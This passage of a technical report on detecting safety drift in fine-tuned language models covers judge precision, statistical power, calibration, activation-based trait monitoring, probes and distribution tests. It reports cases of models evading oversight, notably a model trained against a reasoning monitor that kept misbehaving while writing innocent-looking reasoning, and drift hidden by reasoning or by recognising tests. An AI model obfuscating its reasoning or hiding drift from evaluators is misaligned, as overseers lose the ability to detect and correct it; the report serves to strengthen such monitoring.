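At 72% precision, 28 of every 100 flagged pairs are false alarms, which the judge is meant to remove. It reads the prompt, both answers and the correct label, then decides whether the new answer adds harmful content, treats a harmful assumption as normal, or misses a harm that the old answer pointed out. On 200 pairs that two people also rated, the judge confirmed 82 of the 102 in which they considered the new answer worse and wrongly confirmed 15 of the other 98. If it does equally well on flagged pairs, it would cut the 28 false alarms to about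 4 and keep about 58 of the 72 real cases. But recall would fall, with the cutoff and the judge together finding only about 65% of all worse answers.

The audit produced 187 more false positives when it used the model's own predicted label instead of the correct one, often because it treated an appropriate mention of a group difference as harmful.

However, some of the published figures don't fit together. Pan and colleagues also report that 95% of the fine-tuned model's answers had a toxicity score below about 0.00013. At most 5% of the pairs, or about 81, could then have risen by more than 0.01, yet the judge confirmed 435. Pan and colleagues may also have given the judge pairs that the cutoff had not flagged, or the two sets of scores may not be comparable. The 26.8% is therefore safer to read as the judge's estimate of how many answers got worse than as proof that a 0.01 cutoff finds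 them. The same doubt applies to the other counts in the last column of the table.

### How small a change a comparison can find

Using the same prompts for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. Some prompts draw high scores from any model, and pairing cancels that variation. Suppose each version's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ across prompts, and the two versions' scores have correlation $\rho$. Over $n$ prompts, the variance of the average difference is

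$$\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

With two separate sets of prompts, $\rho$ is zero. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of prompts needed, and a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to a fifth.

Pairing can't remove the randomness in the models, which write a different answer each time. In Kaplan's comparisons, this randomness caused most of the remaining noise, while the automatic scorer caused 2% to 16% of it. Adding questions is therefore a better first step toward a more precise result than improving the scorer.

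Rewording old questions helps much less than adding new ones, because answers to the same question are correlated. This correlation multiplied the variance of Kaplan's comparisons by up to three, so 180 answers to 30 reworded questions could give no more information than 60 independent answers. An analyst who ignored this would underestimate the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a measurement, by a factor of up to 1.7. At that maximum, a test meant to give false alarms in 5% of comparisons would give them in about 26%. Kaplan avoids the problem by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their wordings, and measuring how much the result varies.

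Once the standard error is right, the minimum detectable drift follows from it. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the measurement to pass that limit 80% of the time, the true change must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable drift is therefore

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}.$$

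Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. With Kaplan's 30 questions, the minimum is about 3 percentage points for a model that gives the desired answer 95% of the time. For models whose answers vary more, it is about 6.5 to 11 points, and lowering it to 5 would take 50 to 140 questions. Raising the chance of detection from 80% to 95% requires either more questions or a minimum detectable drift 1.29 times as large.

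Kaplan also measured false alarms directly by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. Of 120 such comparisons, 3 (2.5%) showed a statistically significant difference, which is within the 5% false alarm rate that the test allows.

Rare events need far larger samples. Suppose a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from $p_1 = 0.4\%$ to $p_2 = 0.9\%$. The number of independent replies needed from each version is

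$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 4{,}000.$$

Even samples that large would contain only about 16 misaligned replies before the change and 36 after it. If the replies are correlated, the required sample size could triple. Betley's original test of emergent misalignment took all its replies from eight questions, and Kaplan argues that such a test has only eight independent units, however many times the model answers each question.

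Graded scores can be used to detect a rise in bad replies from a far smaller sample than pass/block results require, but only for some kinds of change. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, and the rate of bad replies goes from 0.4% to 0.9% because the whole distribution moves toward a fixed cutoff. The mean then rises by 0.29 standard deviations, and about 190 replies from each version are enough to detect it. That advantage disappears if an extra 0.5% of replies turn bad and the rest stay the same, so an operator checking a new version should look at both the mean score and the number of bad replies.

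### Scores that don't mean what they seem to

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of harm, so that about 80% of the texts scored 0.8 are harmful. Many scores aren't calibrated, and all six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. Classifiers built for safety did better on average, but a classifier can judge texts accurately and still give unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers in its comparison, but their confidence was less reliable than a competitor's. OpenAI states in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it calibrates its scores to reflect the likelihood that content matches a category.

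The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant $T$, fitted on labeled examples. A $T$ above 1 pulls extreme scores toward the middle. Hu's fitted values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.68. The scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so a drift test that uses only the order of scores will give the same result with or without it. Calibration matters when someone has to decide how serious a drift is, because only calibrated scores can be read as probabilities of harm. If the average calibrated score rises from 0.02 to 0.03, roughly one more output in every hundred is harmful.

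Fitting $T$ requires labels, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that labeled data may not exist for real users' inputs or for responses from unfamiliar models. A model that has drifted far enough becomes unfamiliar, so the operator needs some newly labeled outputs to check whether the old $T$ still works.

### When nearly everything gets the top mark

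Kaplan had a judge rate replies from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned), and 97% of the reference model's replies scored 7. A reply can become somewhat more self-serving and still deserve a 7, so a scale used this way can miss gradual drift, as a pass-or-block threshold does. The ratings showed almost no change in a version of the model fine-tuned on data that was three-quarters harmful advice, although other measurements showed that the training had affected it.

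A finer scale wouldn't help much if the judge still gave nearly every reply the highest grade. Kaplan's remedy is to write harder questions, on which the unchanged model starts well away from both ends of the scale. Answers in the middle of the scale vary more, so the test needs more of them. A small standard error at the top of the scale may mean that the model is stable, or just that the scale can't show the change.

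### When training or selection targets the proxy

A proxy is useful because it usually rises and falls with harm. Training a model to lower the proxy can break that link, since the model may learn to lower the score without reducing the harm. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read another model's written reasoning, and training penalized that model whenever the monitor detected misbehavior. The model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

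DART includes a milder case, in which Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the model again after the audit on safer versions of its bad answers, keeping only rewrites with a lower toxicity score than the original. The model's median toxicity then fell by 13.7%, to below where it had started. That fall is weak evidence of less harm, because they had used the same score to choose the training texts. They also used the test prompts in this fine-tuning, so the drop in confirmed cases from 435 to 119 doesn't show how the model would do on new prompts.

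The best protection is a second grader that isn't used in training or selection. When the team tested the repaired model on HateCheck, a public set of hateful and harmless statements, toxicity fell but the average score from a separate hate-speech classifier rose by 62%. Most of this rise was a false alarm. The original model had declined to answer 31.5% of the prompts, and on the prompts it did answer, the score rose by only 4.6%. People who reviewed the outputs with the largest increases judged more than 83% of them harmless, typically because the model had quoted a hateful claim to reject it. An operator can therefore use disagreements between two graders to choose which outputs a person should read, though a disagreement doesn't prove that either grader is right.

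### When the grader itself changes

Graders change in ordinary use. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. An operator who compares this month's stored scores with last year's could mistake an upgrade for drift. Changing a judge's instructions can also change its grades. Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and in 4 of them the judge went from mostly flagging too much to mostly missing harm, or the reverse.

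The remedy is to score the stored old outputs and the new ones with the same grader version and prompt. Kaplan argues that the grader's biases then cancel, so it doesn't need to be more capable than the model it grades. But the biases cancel only if the grader makes the same errors on both sets of outputs. In the Korean experiment by Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, the same classifier scored both sets and still overstated the rise in harmful answers. People still have to check a sample from each set.

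An update to the underlying model could severely degrade a classifier that works on its embeddings. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated such an update by perturbing the embeddings used by a simple toxicity classifier. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong verdicts came with high confidence, so monitoring the classifier's confidence would have given little warning.

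The collapse may have taken a much larger disturbance than the paper describes, which is a rotation of the embeddings by about 1 degree. That figure is correct if every embedding moves by 0.02 in one fixed direction. But the paper explains the collapse with random noise of that size in each of 896 coordinates, which by its own formula rotates an embedding by about 31 degrees.

All the disturbances were synthetic, and the paper leaves open how large the shifts from real model updates are. Its results show how an embedding classifier can fail but don't measure how often that happens. They still support the paper's recommendation to retrain such a classifier with every model update and test it on newly labeled examples.

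## Reading drift from inside the model, and what answers can hide

Grading outputs can reveal drift only if the drift shows in the outputs. Anyone who has a model's weights can also examine its activations. An internal reading measures how far those activations have moved along a direction associated with a trait, such as honesty or power-seeking. It is another continuous proxy, but it describes the model as a whole rather than a single answer.

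### Finding a trait direction

For each token, the activations at one layer of a language model form a list of several thousand numbers. Such a list marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, and text that shows a trait tends to land in a different part of the space from text that doesn't. In 2025 Chen and colleagues published a recipe for finding the direction from one part to the other, which they called a persona vector. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows it in five steps:

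1. Write opposed system prompts (standing instructions to the model), some encouraging the trait and some its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have a judge model grade the answers, and keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 for coherence and for showing what the prompt asked for.
4. Average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all answers of each kind, and subtract one average from the other.
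5. Choose a layer to read, usually near the middle of the network.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the subtraction as

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x),$$

where $D^+$ holds the answers that show the trait, $D^-$ holds those that don't, and $h(x)$ is the average activation over answer $x$ at the chosen layer. Whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, largely cancels.

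The remaining difference could still be incidental. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding multiples of $v$ to the activations while the model writes, and seeing whether the trait gets stronger. Zeng and colleagues tried this with 53 traits. In Qwen3-8B, steering clearly strengthened 28 of them. The model already expressed another 24 strongly without steering, so the test is less informative for those.

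The recipe can also fail. The open model gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers even when instructed to, which left $D^+$ empty, so Zeng and colleagues had to use a direction from a fine-tuned copy of the model. Building a reading can therefore be harder for a well-guarded model, at least for the traits that matter most.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes evidence that persona vectors predict the personality changes narrow fine-tuning produces, and that adding a misaligned direction to a model's activations induces misalignment while subtracting it suppresses the effect.

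To measure drift, an operator scales the direction to length 1 and calls it $d$, then runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model. If $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{new}}$ are the average activations, the change in the reading is

$$\Delta s = (\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}}) \cdot d.$$

Movement at right angles to $d$ leaves the reading unchanged, however large it is.

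### Trait-space monitoring during fine-tuning

Nghiem and colleagues track seven directions in the model's activations, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They call this trait-space monitoring. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts in favor and five against, and combined each with 30 questions, which gave 150 activations on each side. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they don't need the model to produce a harmful answer. The directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed afterward.

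The team fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples per run and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded the seven changes. They also had the model answer 72 open-ended questions and called a checkpoint dangerous if a judge found more than 6% of the usable answers misaligned. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven changes.

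The random forests learned from four training sets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes complied with harmful requests. The test used three others, which contained risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of the 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of those and falsely flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones.

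| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits affected how many dangerous checkpoints the monitor missed. It missed 36.9% with seven directions for qualities like verbosity and formality, and 43.9% with random directions.

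One number per model often isn't enough to describe drift. Fine-tuning Llama on subtly wrong advice made it misaligned far more often than fine-tuning it on insecure code did, yet the two resulting models had moved almost equally far along the axis that accounts for most drift. They differed in how the movement was spread over the seven traits.

The random forest's 2.0% false alarm rate is probably lower than a new user would get. The rate was 11.6% with boosted trees, a close relative of the random forest, and 21.1% with a linear model. Results on the calibration data gave little reason to prefer the random forest to boosted trees, so an operator could easily have picked boosted trees instead.

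Two of the three test sets also resembled the bad medical advice in the calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld all harmful advice from calibration, the monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also withheld a set of stories praising reckless sports, it missed 68.0%, because the calibration data then included almost no dangerous checkpoints from three of the four models. The monitor can detect a new kind of harmful training, but only if it was calibrated on dangerous checkpoints that another kind of training produced in the same model.

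### A cheaper check more than an early warning

The activation monitor usually did not detect drift before it showed in the model's behavior. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The design makes a short lead likely, because the random forest is trained to predict the current misalignment rate and not a future one.

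The monitor's main advantage is that it takes less computation. A check takes one pass over 115 prompts, with no answers to generate or judge, and an operator can run the full behavioral test only on checkpoints that the monitor flags. The five false alarms in this experiment were also fairly harmless, because all of them occurred in runs that later became dangerous and none in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

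The calibration doesn't transfer well to other training methods, models or prompt wordings. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, activations stopped moving along the main axis by step 10, compared with about step 60 in the LoRA runs, and the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, though recalibrating on that model cut the misses to 9. Just rewording the system prompts that define the traits raised misses from 1.8% to 8.8%.

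The most serious failure involved models that were already misaligned at the start. The monitor never raised an alarm on them, even after recalibration. An internal reading, like any comparison with a reference, can't reveal harm that the reference already contains.

### Linear probes

Trait readings average over many prompts to describe a model. A linear probe applies the same kind of arithmetic to a single text, and returns a graded score between 0 and 1:

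$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on labeled examples.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. The probes use activations the model already computes when it reads a prompt, so they add almost no computation. The better probes performed about as well as separate classifiers that need 2% to 9% of the main model's computation. For comparison, filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25%.

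A probe that averages activations over a whole prompt works badly on long prompts, because the other tokens dilute the signal from a short dangerous passage. One of the better versions scores every token and keeps a moving average in which the newest token counts for half, then reports the highest value the average reaches. A single token with a score of 1 among zeros gives 0.5, and three in a row give 0.875, no matter how long the prompt is.

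Probes are useful for monitoring drift because they take little enough compute to run on all traffic. But Cunningham and colleagues tested them only on prompts, and not against attackers who knew about them. If fine-tuning changes the model's activations, a probe trained on the old ones may also become unreliable, as a classifier does when its embeddings change. An operator could run the probe on a frozen copy of the old model, but this means processing every text twice, which loses most of the compute advantage.

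### Kaplan's experiment

Kaplan tested how well internal readings and answers agree when the strength of the drift is known. Kaplan used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Both were fine-tuned on 6,000 medical questions with answers that were either correct or subtly harmful. The share of harmful answers, or dose, ranged from 0 to 100%, with nine intermediate doses for Qwen and two for Llama. The questions and the amount of training were the same at every dose.

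Three sets of questions measured behavior. The self-interest set tested whether the model declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs, and the oversight set tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The third set was the HarmBench requests. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a trial in which the combined score over seven dimensions did not change detectably, although the self-interest score had fallen by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the main experiment to avoid counting a lucky result twice.

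As a null test, Kaplan compared an unchanged model with itself. Two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. Over 40 pairs, the positive and negative differences nearly canceled, averaging 0.6 points, so the test had no noticeable bias toward finding drift.

Finally, Kaplan took internal readings using Nghiem and colleagues' published code. The table shows changes from the version trained only on correct advice. The internal column gives the change in Qwen's power-seeking reading as a percentage of the change at a dose of 100%.

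| Dose | Self-interest, Qwen reasoning on (points) | Self-interest, Qwen reasoning off (points) | Self-interest, Llama (points) | Qwen's power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

At a dose of 75%, the model had shifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on, well within the noise, and by 30.4 points with reasoning off, using the same weights. On medical questions it hadn't trained on, the model gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

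The power-seeking reading matched the behavior with reasoning off. Both had reached 71% of their full shift at the 75% dose. The match was less close for Llama, where the reading had reached 94% and self-interest 61%.

This agreement arises partly because Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, at the end of the prompt, which is the state from which the model answers directly. The readings show that fine-tuning had changed the model, but not what happens inside it once it starts to reason.

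### How a little reasoning hides the drift

To find out how much reasoning is needed, Kaplan let Qwen reason for a fixed number of tokens, then cut it off and had it answer.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Self-interest drift at 75% dose (points) | Self-interest drift at 100% dose (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| 256 | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 | −4.4 | −16.9 |

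At the 75% dose, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the drift, even though the model was usually cut off before it finished. Allowing more reasoning hid little more, and with 4,096 tokens a drift of 4.4 points remained. This one was statistically detectable. In the main experiment, Kaplan had discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, which may have removed some of the most drifted replies.

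The zero-token row uses the same prompt as switching reasoning off, but drift at the 75% dose was 20.9 points here and 30.4 in the main experiment. A third run gave 22.9. The drift is large in every run, but a single run doesn't measure its size precisely.

A model could reason its way to a misaligned position and then write an acceptable answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that pattern in 40 to 80% of the misaligned responses of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It was rare here, appearing in 6 of 349 replies at the 75% dose. The model also doesn't seem to have behaved well just because it recognized a test. Judges rated the questions as very test-like, but answers to the most test-like questions drifted no less than the others.

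Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- **Training without reasoning.** The medical examples contained only questions and answers, so fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Any reasoning phase would then move it back toward its older behavior. In support, 256 tokens of dots or of one repeated sentence cut drift at the 75% dose from 23 points to 15. This evidence is weak, since only one of four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.
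- **Deliberation.** Reasoning may give the original safety training a chance to override the new inclination. This would explain why 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning cut the drift to 5 points, much further than filler did.
- **A ceiling.** Reasoning makes every version more aligned, including the one trained on correct advice, which leaves less room for differences to show.

The ceiling can explain only part of the effect. With reasoning off, 87.8% of answers were aligned at the 0% dose and 57.4% at the 75% dose, a gap of 1.68 on the logit scale. With reasoning on, the 0% version reached 96.6%. If the logit gap had stayed the same, the 75% version would have scored about 84%, a drift of 12 points instead of the 1.2 observed.

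Fine-tuning on answers that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but Kaplan hasn't run that experiment. It also isn't known whether reasoning hides drift over such a wide range of doses in larger models. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on harmful medical advice and still found misaligned answers with reasoning on. That agrees with Kaplan's result at the 100% dose, but they didn't test intermediate doses.

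Companies often shorten or disable a model's reasoning to save time and money. If a fine-tuned model has drifted but its reasoning has kept the drift out of its answers, this change alone could cause a sudden increase in harmful answers. The increase may seem to the operator to have no cause, since the weights are the same. A safety test with reasoning on covers only deployments that keep it on, so Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

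### Correct advice also moves the readings

Internal readings respond to much more than harm. In Qwen, fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful content. If the harmful content adds 1 unit, the version trained on correct advice is 2 units from the original model and the fully harmful version is 3. An alarm that fires at any shift of more than 1 unit from the original would flag both.

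Kaplan treats the first 2 units as a general effect of fine-tuning, because the model trained on correct advice was no more self-interested than before. But with reasoning off, that model refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original, and its Llama counterpart refused 19 points fewer. Kaplan didn't plan these comparisons in advance, and the test battery is small. Still, some of what looks like a false alarm may be a real loss of safety that the power-seeking label doesn't describe.

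The best reference for isolating the effect of suspect data is a matched benign fine-tune. The operator trains a second copy of the model on harmless answers to the same questions, with the same settings and number of examples. The general effects of fine-tuning are then present in both copies, so the difference between them comes from the content of the answers. To learn what fine-tuning did as a whole, the operator should also compare the benign copy with the original model, using behavioral tests.

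Nghiem and colleagues ran such a comparison with the stories about reckless sports, using GPT-4o to write a safety-conscious version for each prompt. Models trained on the reckless stories ended with misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, while those trained on the safe versions ended below 0.5%. But activations moved a long way in both cases. The benign drift was 72% as large as the dangerous drift in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. The seven-trait monitor generally worked well, with false alarms on 2 of 216 safe checkpoints, but it missed 4 of Qwen's 8 dangerous ones.

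Long training makes the problem worse. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on harmless instructions for 626 steps, about five times as long as their usual runs. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis falsely flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. They then added another long benign run to the calibration data and made the alarm account for the number of steps. False alarms disappeared in three models and fell to 2.8% in Gemma, and the alarm missed no checkpoints in an equally long run on risky financial advice.

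Randomness in training also adds noise to the readings. When Kaplan repeated the 100% fine-tune with a different random seed, which changes the starting point of the training, some readings differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. Changing the selection of test prompts moved them by only 1 to 3%. Error bars that reflect only the choice of prompts are therefore much too narrow, and an operator has to repeat the training to learn how noisy a reading is.

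The power-seeking readings of the two seeds differed by 16% of the full shift. If that is typical, the minimum detectable drift for one pair of fine-tunes is about 2.8 × 16%, or 45% of the full shift, which Qwen reached at a dose near 50%. A single pair of runs is weak evidence for this estimate. Using the same seed for both copies, as Kaplan did across the series of doses, might reduce the noise, but it's unclear by how much.

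### Claims of detection at low doses

A careful attacker, or a careless data supplier, would contaminate a small part of a training set rather than three-quarters of it. With 7.5% of the training set contaminated, Kaplan's readings for power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility each differed from zero by no more than 1% of the full shift, and the confidence reading had moved 6% in the wrong direction.

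Harmlessness was the exception, at 23%. Kaplan discounts this figure because harmlessness had the smallest full shift, so its percentages should be the noisiest. But the two seeds differed by only 2% on harmlessness, and its reading stayed ahead of the rest, at 54% for a dose of 25% and 81% for a dose of 50%. The 23% may be a real early sign, but one training run at each of these doses is too few to tell.

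Parekh (2026) makes a much stronger claim in *CANARY*, reporting perfect detection of harmful medical advice at doses from 1% to 20%. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers used the same tool to look for changes without choosing traits beforehand. They compared a model's features before and after fine-tuning and found several that correspond to misaligned personas, including a toxic one.

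Parekh runs 10 to 30 unlabeled prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model, subtracts the activations, and passes the difference through the autoencoder. Parekh then removes the features that mostly reflect writing style and scores the fine-tuned model by the squared length of what remains. The ROC-AUC, here the chance that a contaminated model scores higher than a clean one, was 100% at every dose.

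Several details cast doubt on that result. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations at a dose of 1% and 3.67 at 20%, so twenty times as much harmful data barely widened it. Parekh's own formula for the detection limit, which assumes that the score rises in proportion to the dose, predicts a ROC-AUC of only about 62% at a dose of 1% with the published values. A score that barely responds to the dose could reflect an incidental difference between the clean and contaminated runs.

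The main tests also used a model with only half a billion parameters. At a 5% dose, the ROC-AUC was about 82% for the larger SmolLM2. It was between 82% and 86% when Parekh fine-tuned the main model with a very small LoRA adapter. Many commercial fine-tuning services also use LoRA, as did Kaplan and Nghiem and colleagues, whose adapters were somewhat larger.

Parekh also reports that doses below 7.5% have no visible effect on the model's outputs. The output test used 30 prompts and counted as positive if more than 5% of the answers were harmful, meaning at least two. A model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time would pass this test 55% of the time. The test is therefore weak, and a larger one might have detected an effect at these doses.

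A control experiment supports the method. When Parekh mixed in a harmless legal persona or random tokens instead of harmful advice, the score did not distinguish the result from a clean fine-tune. The method also measures movement in any direction the filter keeps, so it could catch changes that tracking seven named traits would miss. Kaplan's near-zero readings don't refute it, because the two studies differ in their models, readings and references.

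But the two sets of results don't support relying on detection at doses of 5 to 10% in a model of ordinary size. Even at 25%, Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved by only 20% of its full shift, not much more than the difference between two seeds. Running Parekh's method on Kaplan's series of doses, with several seeds at each, would directly test whether detection works at low doses.

### Who can take an internal reading

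Every method in this section requires access to a model's activations, so in practice only the model's developer or someone with its weights can use them. Measuring drift also requires a trusted earlier version for comparison. A business that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service usually has neither. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* ranks the internal features of GPT-4o by how much training on bad advice changes them, an analysis that no customer could repeat. When a provider updates a model under the same name, it could compare activations from before and after the update, but its customers can only compare answers.

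If the provider lets outsiders switch off a model's reasoning, they can partly substitute for an internal reading by asking the same questions with reasoning on and off. In Kaplan's experiment, the answers without reasoning closely tracked the internal power-seeking reading. This method works only for traits the questions cover, and it fails if a model recognizes the test and deliberately hides its drift. Neither Kaplan nor Nghiem and colleagues tested that case.

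## Comparing whole distributions between two periods

An operator who can't examine a model's activations still has the classifier's score for every output. Comparing only the average scores from two periods can miss a change, because very different sets of scores can have the same average. A two-sample test compares all the scores from a reference period with all the scores from the current one, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

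### How the shape can change below the threshold

Scores can move a long way below the threshold without changing the flag rate. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.5:

| Score | Share of outputs, reference period | Share of outputs, current period |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 7% | 12% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 2% | 7% |
| 0.5 and above | 1% | 1% |

The filter flags 1% of outputs in both periods, but the share scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 has more than tripled. A search that checks its candidates against a filter could produce this pattern, since the outputs it selects cluster just below the threshold.

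The mean also rises in this example, but the distribution can change shape while the mean stays the same. This can happen when some answers become more harmful and others become blander, so that the two changes cancel out in the mean.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $F_{\text{cur}}(x)$ the same share for current scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

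$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{cur}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x) \right|.$$

In the example, 90% of reference scores but only 80% of current scores are at or below 0.1, so $D$ is at least 0.10. With $m$ reference scores and $n$ current ones, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when

$$D > 1.358\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}}.$$

$D$ uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how far they have moved. If a tenth of all outputs rise from 0.11, $D$ is 0.10 whether they rise to 0.12 or to 0.45.

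With very large samples, the KS test detects changes too small to matter. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give an example from banking in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. If the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, the test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%. They suggest also measuring the size of the change, for instance by the overlap between the two distributions, which is 99.5% here and 90% in the invented example.

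Running a two-sample test on a classifier's outputs has some experimental support. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting altered data in image collections. Comparing the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best overall, ahead of methods that compared the raw images. However, this approach can't detect a change that doesn't affect the classifier's outputs, such as a rise in politely worded falsehoods.

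### The population stability index

Banks check whether their current loan applicants still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model, and the measure they use most is the population stability index. It sorts scores into $k$ bins. If bin $j$ holds a share $q_j$ of the reference scores and $p_j$ of the current ones, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

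Each term multiplies the change in a bin's share by the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old one, so growth in a nearly empty bin adds more to the total than the same growth in a large one. In the example, the 0.3 to 0.5 bin contributes 0.063 of the total of 0.101, although the lowest bin's share changed by twice as many percentage points.

By a common rule of thumb, as du Pisanie and colleagues report, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2. These limits ignore the sample size. When nothing has changed and the reference is very large, chance alone gives an average index of about

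$$\frac{k-1}{n}.$$

With 10 bins and 50 current scores, that average is 0.18, close to the limit of 0.2. With 200 scores, it is 0.045. An empty bin makes the index infinite, so software has to replace the bin's zero share with a small positive one.

The choice of bins matters as much as the limit. Suppose 4% of outputs become harmful and their scores move into a range that held only 0.1% of outputs before. If that range has its own bin, the index is about 0.15. If each bin instead holds a tenth of the reference scores, as is common, the same change gives an index of only 0.013.

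### Maximum mean discrepancy

KS and the stability index work on one number at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole embeddings, so it can detect a change in what texts are about even if their harm scores stay the same. It starts from a measure of similarity between two embeddings $x$ and $y$, usually the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

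which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \overline{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{old,new}},$$

where each term is an average similarity over pairs. If nothing has changed, an old text is on average as similar to a new text as to another old one, and the terms cancel. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each period but 0.55 between them, the squared discrepancy is 0.10. To see whether that could be chance, the operator pools the texts, reassigns them to the two periods at random many times, and checks how often the shuffled value is as large as the real one.

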